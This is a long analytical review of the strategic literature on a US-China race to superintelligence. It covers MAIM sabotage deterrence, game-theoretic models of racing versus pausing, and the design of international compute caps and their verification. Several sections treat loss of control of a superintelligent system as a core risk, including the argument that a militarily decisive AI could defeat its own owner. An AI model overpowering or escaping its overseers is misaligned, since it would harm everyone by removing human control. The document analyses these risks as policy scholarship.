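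The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but few outsiders would notice a laboratory relying more heavily on AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation steps are a better answer, since a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these more easily, but they would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI for longer.

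MIRI also finds the proposal circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to make the threat.

The danger of escalation is the objection that should worry governments most. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even milder forms of sabotage could be risky for China. A missile strike on an American data centre would be far riskier. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce it.

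They are right that states might attack one another's AI projects without any formal doctrine, but a doctrine could make attacks more likely by encouraging armed forces to prepare for them and governments to treat them as normal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't determine whether MAIM or an uncontrolled race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could instead protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits and agreed steps.

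Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Developers can restart training from the last undamaged version of a model, move the training to another site or spread it across many smaller ones. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the role-play exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. In the calculation above, lowering *s* from 80% to 20% while *q* stays at 50% reduces the acceptable risk of war from 20% to 5%.

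Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres, and that protecting it would divert time and resources from the race. That is true for now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make such concentrations of computing power unnecessary. If so, MAIM could delay superintelligence but not hold it back indefinitely, and Hendrycks and Khoja ask only for a delay of some years.

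A state might also have little to lose by ignoring the threat. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the state towards less provocative methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it carried on regardless, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. This reply gives more reason to expect that MAIM would slow states down than that it would stop them.

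Some researchers would rather reduce the fear that motivates threats of preventive war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to such threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think countries race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country confident that it could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to race or to attack.

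### Would the leader get far enough ahead?

The case for racing and the case for MAIM both assume that one state could gain a decisive lead. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe questioned this in 2023, arguing from the history of technologies that spread through the whole economy that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and a superintelligence that designed a better drone would still need factories to build it. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which makes a surge in production less likely.

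Rivals could also catch up by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, of which only the highest protects a company against a determined operation by a major state. AI companies are generally believed to be at level two or three. In the earlier example, a rival that stole the leader's model six months into the recursion could make up most of five years' worth of progress in a day. The rival would still need enough computing power to use the model, and China has less than the United States.

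The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single index, on which the frontier has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Seven months' progress at that rate is about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of that size is very unlikely to let one country defeat a nuclear power.

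More recent evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The study covered only cybersecurity tasks. In April 2026, the American government's testing centre put the newest model from China's DeepSeek about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed.

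That conclusion goes further than the ranking supports. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, and the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the benchmark results do not settle whether China has caught up. The most important ability for a decisive advantage is speeding up AI research, and a model can do well in a general ranking without being equally good at that.

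These measurements count against the idea that the United States is already pulling away. They are weaker evidence about a recursion, because the steady trend comes from a period when people still directed the research. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point against critics who rely on the small gap. But a recursion would not automatically multiply the leader's lead by ten, since the leader might run out of computing power or easy discoveries, and a rival might steal the results.

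Even a large lead might not last. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at managing its risks and recovering from accidents. This is more plausible if the winner has gained an economic lead than if it can already disarm everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the payoffs of the race. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, in which a lone racer gets 4 and the other side 0, both get 3 if they hold back, and both get 2 if they race. They reduce the value of racing together to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain:

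| Revised payoffs | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but only because A gets 3 whether or not it races if B holds back. If B races, A still does better by racing, so the slightest doubt about B would be enough reason for A to race. For A to hold back despite such doubt, joint restraint has to be worth more than 3, and they suggest that cooperation would bring further benefits. If these raised its value to 4, A should hold back whenever it thought B more likely than not to do the same. They also leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, since human extinction could be far worse than domination.

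### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A state's best choice therefore depends on what it believes its rival is doing. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to human-level AI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies released many frontier models for anyone to download. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the claim that it was racing to human-level AI.

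China's progress since then doesn't settle the question, because a country can build excellent AI for its economy without trying to build superintelligence. Moonshot's plan to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model is hard to reconcile with a bid for monopoly, since it would also give the technology to China's rivals. But that was one company's decision, and releasing a model openly can also be a sensible way for a follower to weaken the leader. A secret state programme could still exist alongside open commercial models, though the public evidence makes it look unlikely.

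If China isn't racing, the case for an American race is much less urgent. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism would make China less likely to race, but also less likely to sabotage an American project in time. Fear of retaliation is therefore weakest as a reason for restraint while China doubts that superintelligence is coming, and an American government might be tempted to use that period to get ahead. It would be betting that China wouldn't change its mind before the project was finished.

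## How the two motives combine in one state's decision

A government that takes superintelligence seriously must weigh the danger of losing control of a system it builds against the danger of holding back and being dominated by a rival that builds one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the two dangers are linked, because the conditions that would make superintelligence decisive would also make it harder to control.

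### Would a decisive system be harder to control?

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI is decisive only if capabilities leap ahead too fast for rivals to keep up or interfere.
2. Control is hardest during such a leap, because methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on far more capable ones, and there is little time to devise new ones.
3. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner, so losing control of it would be as bad as possible.
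4. A state that expects a decisive advantage should therefore also expect a higher accident risk than one that expects only ordinary military gains.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, only on what makes it likelier.

The claim about the leap is the easiest to doubt. Military advantage is relative, so if AI improves gradually, rivals can build their own and stay roughly level. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a leader might still pull away through slow but sustained gains. They think this is less likely, because the losing states would see it coming in time to attack the project or steal from it, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

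A state can see a defeat coming and still be unable to prevent it. If it is afraid to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres today, it may still be afraid after watching that rival pull ahead for five years. A lead can also become very large without a sudden leap. If the military capability of two equal states grew by 30% and 15% a year, one would be 3.4 times as capable as the other after ten years. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling up with no agreement to slow down. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at today's rate. Neither lead would necessarily overcome nuclear deterrence.

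If a gradual lead can be decisive, the leader might have years to test its systems, and the link between winning the race and losing control of AI is weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest. The leader's rivals would also have years to attack. A slower contest might therefore reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of war.

The claim about control is sounder. AI that speeds up research on capabilities could also speed up research on control, which would help the leader keep control as its system becomes more capable. But in a race, the leader has a strong reason to use the extra research capacity on capabilities.

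How bad it would be to lose control of a decisive system depends on where the advantage comes from. Katzke and Futerman expect a militarily decisive system to act on its own, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic. If the advantage came instead from better weapon designs that people built and operated, a state could lose control of its AI and still control its army.

They also argue that a state can't easily avoid both war and haste. To race without a serious risk of war, the United States would need at least one of three things:

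- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- Its project stays secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
- Its rivals think they can still win. The race is then close, and there is no lead to spend on safety.

The large lead that makes caution affordable in the Armstrong model would therefore also give everyone else a reason to attack.

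A safe victory might also be worth less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled a system that gave their state a decisive advantage would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A state that raced to protect its democracy could therefore lose it. That risk makes winning less valuable to citizens, though not necessarily to the officials who decide whether to race.

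### A 10% danger against a 20% danger

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. The government cares above all about survival, so it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. Holding back is therefore twice as likely to lead to the worst outcome, so the United States builds.

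The government does this even though it takes the accident risk seriously and knows that a failure could kill everyone. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he took the opposite view, that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't think restraint requires governments to be so selfless.

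Holding back does require a lower estimate of the chance that the rival will build. It would become the safer choice for the United States if the American estimate for China fell below 10%. Inspections that reduced the estimate from 20% to 5% would therefore be enough, even though the technology would be no less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Verification changes what each state believes about the other without changing the payoffs.

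The example leaves out the danger of war, which the paper puts first. Suppose building might also provoke a war as bad as domination. If the chance of that war were above about 11%, building would carry more than a 20% chance of a terrible outcome, and the United States should hold back even without inspections.

Whether domination is as bad as loss of control is also debatable. Suppose it is only a quarter as bad, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back is then as bad as a 6.5% chance of loss of control, and the United States should not build. If domination is half as bad, the figure rises to 11%, and the United States should still build, but only by a narrow margin.

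Seeing defeat as less bad can also make racing more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also argues that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, but concludes that this preference could make breaking an agreement more tempting when the accident risk is low. The conclusions differ because the United States in the example would win any race it entered, so only holding back exposes it to domination. In a close race, a state that races may also lose, so racing looks less dangerous if defeat is less bad.

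Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They illustrate this by giving each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

The numbers are illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that a state wants only to survive. Such a state gains little from dominating a rival that has already stopped, so even a modest accident risk is enough to make it stop too. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake, or the wealth that came with it, might still prefer to build.

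### Putting both motives into one payoff

Roussel and colleagues allow for such a government. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause, and the following quantities determine the result:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W* | The winner's advantage, from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything) |
| *C* | The cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1 |
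| *s* | The probability that a racing winner's AI is safe, which they set at 0.85. A pausing winner's AI is always safe |
| *Δ* | The leader's advantage in capability |
| *σ* | Technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning |
| *P* | A state's chance of winning if both states race or both pause |

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control of its AI. In this model, unlike the Armstrong model, a disaster can be far worse than losing to the worst enemy.

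The leader's *P* is 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), and the laggard's is the remainder. If the states are equally capable, each has a 50% chance. Racing makes a state faster by 1 − *s*. If its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises to

*P*ᴿ = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*B*)), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

Suppose the rival is pausing. Racing raises a state's chance of winning from *P* to *P*ᴿ, which is worth *W*(*P*ᴿ − *P*). But each win now has a probability of 1 − *s* of turning from 1 into −*C*, which costs *P*ᴿ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*). The state should pause if the cost is at least as large as the gain. Solving for *C* gives the cooperation threshold:

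*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Now suppose the rival is racing. If the state pauses, its chance of winning falls to *P*ˢ = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^*B*). The wins it gives up go to the rival, whose AI is safe with probability *s*, so they cost the state *sW*(*P* − *P*ˢ). In return, the wins it keeps are safe, which is worth *P*ˢ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*). Pausing is better above the unilateral threshold:

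*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If two rivals are equal, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2, a state that races alone wins 68% of the time and one that pauses alone wins 32%. If the rival pauses, a state gains 0.179 by racing but loses 0.102(1 + *C*), so it should pause once *C* reaches about 0.76. If the rival races, a state loses 0.152 by pausing but gains 0.048(1 + *C*), so it should pause only once *C* reaches about 2.16.

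The same calculation for equal rivals with other values gives these ranges:

| *W* | *σ* | Chance that a lone racer wins | Both race | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82% | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

With *W* = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a safe victory is worth 1, so a *C* of 0.76 means that loss of control is worse than defeat by about three quarters of the difference between defeat and victory. Many people would set *C* far higher, because defeat leaves survivors who may recover.

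Restraint is easier when *σ* is higher, because skipping safety work then raises a state's chance of winning by less. It is also easier when the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller. When *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the level of *C* at which joint restraint becomes stable falls by almost half. Easing a rivalry could therefore encourage restraint as much as convincing both sides that AI is considerably more dangerous.

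In this model, both states always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so equal rivals who race below the cooperation threshold are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above the unilateral threshold, each pauses whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

If one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which only the leader pauses. Suppose *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *Δ* = 0.2, so the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. If *C* is below about 1.35, both race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses because it can probably win anyway, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Above 3.56, the only stable outcome is that both pause. Equal rivals would be sure to pause only if *C* were above 8.86.

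A clear lead can therefore make restraint easier, and the laggard needs more persuading. But pausing alone lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%.

### What a pause means in the model

In the model that Roussel and colleagues present as a case for a moratorium, states that pause keep developing superintelligence, but with full precautions, and one state still wins. A joint pause removes all the risk without changing either state's chance of victory, so both states always prefer it to a joint race.

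If both states actually stopped, a state that broke the moratorium would have no competitor and would certainly win. Suppose *W* = 1 and each state values a mutual stop halfway between victory and defeat. The trust dilemma then begins at a *C* of about 2.33, higher than either figure for *W* = 1 in the table. A state that stops while its rival races has no chance of winning and does nothing to make the rival's AI safer, so no value of *C* would lead it to stop alone, and the unilateral threshold disappears.

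The model is therefore better evidence for slow, careful development than for a moratorium. A moratorium requires two states to trust each other, but each might decide to slow down and take care without that trust.

The 15% accident risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it by judgment after comparing surveys with different results. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while an older survey gave 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. If racing gave a state the same speed but carried a 5% risk, the trust dilemma when *σ* = 0.2 would begin at a *C* of about 4.3 instead of 0.76. Governments that agree on how bad a disaster would be can still be in different games if they disagree about how likely it is.

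*σ* measures how much luck decides the race, because one of the states always wins. The paper also misleadingly describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Doubt about whether anyone could build superintelligence would lower the value of both racing and pausing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The title of a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), seems to contradict Katzke and Futerman. In the paper's model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence. The first to do so gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*. A country that keeps the normal pace has a probability *x*, below one half, of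 beating one that accelerates.

If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating is worth 1.6. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is 1, and in a trust dilemma when it is 2.

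The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues therefore doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, only that it would be one if both governments thought the benefits of coming first outweighed the risks. The model also allows for a trust dilemma, which the paper's title doesn't mention. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma because they assume that the risks are extreme and, unlike Abraham and colleagues, that states care mainly about survival.

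The models also differ on whether a state can help by holding back alone. In the RAND model, if one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm even if the careful country comes first, so a country gains nothing by being careful once its rival accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends only on the winner, so a careful state that still wins has prevented an accident.

In another version of the RAND model, countries choose again and again until one of them succeeds. They can cooperate despite a large prize if careful development earns more than accelerating in the meantime. Suppose accelerating brings a net gain of 1 at the moment of success. If the chance of success in each round is 10%, careful development has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating against a careful rival. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. An agreement might therefore work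 while success is distant and fail as it approaches. It is doubtful that careful development would earn more at all, since companies usually accelerate because they expect to earn more that way.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives the probability of disaster above which the race becomes a trust dilemma. Here a pause means that nobody builds, and a state that builds alone is certain to win. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*), which is 10% for *k* = 9 and 1% for *k* = 99.

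The post replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. If a rival builds it secretly and keeps control, it is too late to retaliate. The 50% figure follows from the formula only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good. One commenter thinks this could be true, for example, for a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from dying of old age.

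*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. Ash's worry still matters because it affects how much trust a state needs before it holds back. Suppose the risk is 15% and *k* is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it sees at least a 63% chance that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs at least a 77% chance. Fear of a decisive advantage can therefore prevent an agreement even when the race is a trust dilemma.

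A more pessimistic argument is that the accident risk stops mattering once a race has begun. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are each deciding whether to deploy first. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and only the winner profits from it. If the system is worth *V* and a disaster costs each state *D*, the payoffs are:

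- 0.8*V* − 0.2*D* − 1 for the state that deploys first;
- −0.2*D* for the other.

The expected harm from a disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above 1.25, however large *D* is. But the winner expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above 3.75 when *D* is 10, or above 26.25 when *D* is 100. When *V* is between 1.25 and the higher threshold, each state would deploy at an expected loss to stop the other from doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

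The harm from a disaster cancels out only because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. If waiting gave a state some chance of preventing the disaster, its size would matter again, as it does in a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive.

Tan notes that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The two results are compatible, because even in a trust dilemma a state races once it is sure its rival will. His model is best read as an account of what happens after trust is lost, and as a reason to reach an agreement before then.

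The models differ most in what they take restraint to mean:

| Source | What a state that holds back does | When joint restraint is stable | Can holding back alone be worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | It doesn't build | When the danger is not negligible and states care mainly about survival | Not if the rival is sure to build |
| Roussel and colleagues | It builds with full precautions and may still win | When *C* is above the cooperation threshold | Yes, if *C* is high enough |
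| Abraham and colleagues | It develops AI at a normal pace | When the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating | No |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | It doesn't build | When the risk is above 1/(1 + *k*) | No, unless disaster is certain |

In all four, a large enough accident risk makes joint restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating existential risks, including misuse and misaligned AI. Repeated rounds can help in the RAND model but don't in Root's, so repetition is not a dependable solution.

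None of these papers measures how governments value the outcomes. It is more useful to ask whether a particular government fears an accident enough to prefer a joint halt to winning alone.

### When only one side fears an accident

Two governments may well answer that question differently. Roussel and colleagues use a single value of *C* for both states and leave unequal beliefs to future work. But each state compares its own estimate of *C* with its own thresholds, so one can use the model to work out what would happen if their estimates differed.

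The equal rivals in the example with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2 may disagree about *C*. Suppose state A estimates it at 1.5, and state B, which doubts the accident risk, estimates it at 0.3. B's estimate is below the cooperation threshold of 0.76, so B races whatever A does. A would pause if B did, but its estimate is below 2.16, the threshold for pausing while a rival races, so A races too. If B shared A's estimate, the two would face a trust dilemma and could both pause, so one state's doubt is enough to cause the race.

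If A estimated *C* at 3, it would pause alone. B would then win 68% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be about 10%, compared with 15% if both raced. A's restraint would make everyone, including B, somewhat safer, but it would also make B more likely to dominate. With *σ* = 0.1, A would pause alone only if its estimate of *C* were above 8.86. In the RAND model, A would never pause alone, however much it feared disaster.

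Each government's decision also depends on what it thinks the other believes. At a *C* of 1.5, A should pause if it sees at least a 30% chance that B will pause. Two governments that were both worried enough to pause could still race because each thought the other doubted the danger. A has more to gain from convincing B that AI is dangerous, or from learning that B already thinks so, than from becoming more worried itself.

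A government's decision also depends on what it doubts. A government that dismisses superintelligence altogether has little reason to race for it, while one that expects a decisive advantage but no accident has a strong reason to. Persuading a sceptical rival that superintelligence is possible could therefore make it more likely to race, unless the same evidence also persuades it that control is difficult.

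Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a related argument. He thinks that two governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. An agreement would then be unstable, since each would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. He is right that concern about safety and belief in the value of winning could grow together. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, *C* is measured against the value of winning, so a government that came to think both the prize and the disaster were twice as large would be no more willing to pause. Evidence that developers can't control new capabilities would therefore do more to encourage restraint than impressive capabilities alone, which may do little.

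Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are good evidence of public and expert concern but weaker evidence of what decision-makers believe. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration is determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race, which suggests that its estimate of *C* is low or its estimate of *W* is high.

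Fear of an accident can also be a reason to race. A government that thinks AI is dangerous, but that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, has an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example above, where deployment costs 1 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a state deploys first if *V* is above 1.25. If it thinks its rival's system would have only a 70% chance of being safe, the threshold falls to about 0.63 when a disaster costs 5 and to 0 when a disaster costs 10. In the second case, the state would deploy a system of no value to itself, purely to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

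Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI by saying that others would do it less responsibly. Several rivals can each believe they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. Each then races harder the more seriously it takes the danger. The argument works only if the rival is certain to deploy. A state with good evidence that its rival had stopped could not claim that going ahead would prevent a less careful deployment, and its fear of an accident would again be a reason to hold back.

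## What each motive asks of an agreement

An agreement could give each state evidence that its rival has stopped, but a state that mainly fears domination would want different terms from one that fears an accident. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and let inspectors check that both comply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of this kind, led by the two countries. It would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, because developers could otherwise keep improving their algorithms below the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about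 half of those innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

### One cap, two sets of terms

The two motives lead to different answers to most of the questions that negotiators would face:

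| Question | If the motive is accident risk | If the motive is fear of a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Every country where someone could train a dangerous system | The states that could gain a decisive lead, and any that could catch up while the others hold back |
| What must the agreement limit? | Training that could produce an AI its developers can't control | Anything that could open a large gap between the parties, including algorithms and chips |
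| What must inspectors detect? | Any serious breach, including one by a company acting against its government's wishes | A programme large enough to win, most likely a government's own |
| How fast? | Before the dangerous system exists | While the other side can still respond |
| Should the parties share safety research? | Yes, as widely as possible | Yes, if it keeps them level and doesn't speed up one side's capabilities |
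| Is a joint project acceptable? | Yes, if it is careful | Only if no member could take it over |
| When may they lift the cap? | When developers can reliably control more capable systems | When no party could use such systems to dominate the others |

The deadlines for detection differ because the two harms arrive at different times. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months, a cheater needs a year to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors visit every six months. The visits are frequent enough to catch the cheater before it gains that lead. But a run that began just after one visit would finish two months before the next, and its developers might lose control of the system before the inspectors returned.

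Another difficulty is which countries need to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some countries with much weaker AI programmes stay out. Such a country is unlikely to dominate the United States soon, but it could cause a catastrophic accident if it acquired enough chips and took few precautions. A government worried about accidents would therefore want it to join from the start.

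The two motives lead to more sharply different views of a joint project. Scher and colleagues make a globally monitored development project one of their conditions for ending the agreement. Such a project would remove the competition that leads developers to cut corners. But Finke points out that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. A government that feared domination would ask who commanded the system and what would stop the host country from seizing it. Finke adds that if the agreement couldn't end until a particular state joined the project, that state would have considerable influence over how long the cap lasted.

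### When to lift the cap

The two motives would conflict most sharply if the safety work succeeded. Suppose researchers show, five years into the agreement, that they can reliably control systems far above the cap. A government that signed because of accident risk would then have little reason to keep the cap, while one that signed because it feared domination would have more reason than before, since its rival could now use such a system safely.

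In the earlier example from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, accelerating against a careful rival was worth 1.6, and a shared cost of 2 made the race a trust dilemma. If better control halved that cost to 1, the race would become a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections that had reassured the countries would no longer be enough.

Most of the earlier treaties Finke examined, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, have rules for a state that wants to leave, but none has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

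He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four standards: whether they accurately track the danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. Accuracy is the hardest standard to meet when the signatories disagree about the agreement's purpose, because they then have to agree on why they limited AI as well as on the limit itself. A council of experts might correctly conclude that loss of control had become unlikely while one government still feared for its nuclear deterrent. A fixed end date avoids that argument and is easy to verify, but it doesn't track the danger, and developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the final months preparing to race.

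Finke's solution is to impose the limits first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and he wants signatories to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

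An agreement that expires unless every party extends it suits governments that can agree to stop before they agree on why. But it lets the least worried party decide when it ends, since a country that believed its engineers had solved the problem of controlling advanced AI could refuse an extension. If the agreement instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, the most worried party could keep it in force, and the others might hesitate to sign.

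Finke also wants the eventual conditions to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. He mentions the failure of mutual deterrence as a possible reason for an agreement but leaves it off this list. States that signed because they feared domination would need a further condition, such as a rule that all parties raise the cap together and only while each can still retaliate against the others.

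### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that keeping to a cap can become harder over time even if nobody cheats. The paper, dated November 2026, models a complete pause in capability research between a leading country and a follower six months behind, while both continue their safety research.

The danger is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to win before the other side can respond. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and the follower slows down as the gap closes and there is less to learn. The leader's response window, the time it has to detect the breakout and act, is therefore 12 months at first.

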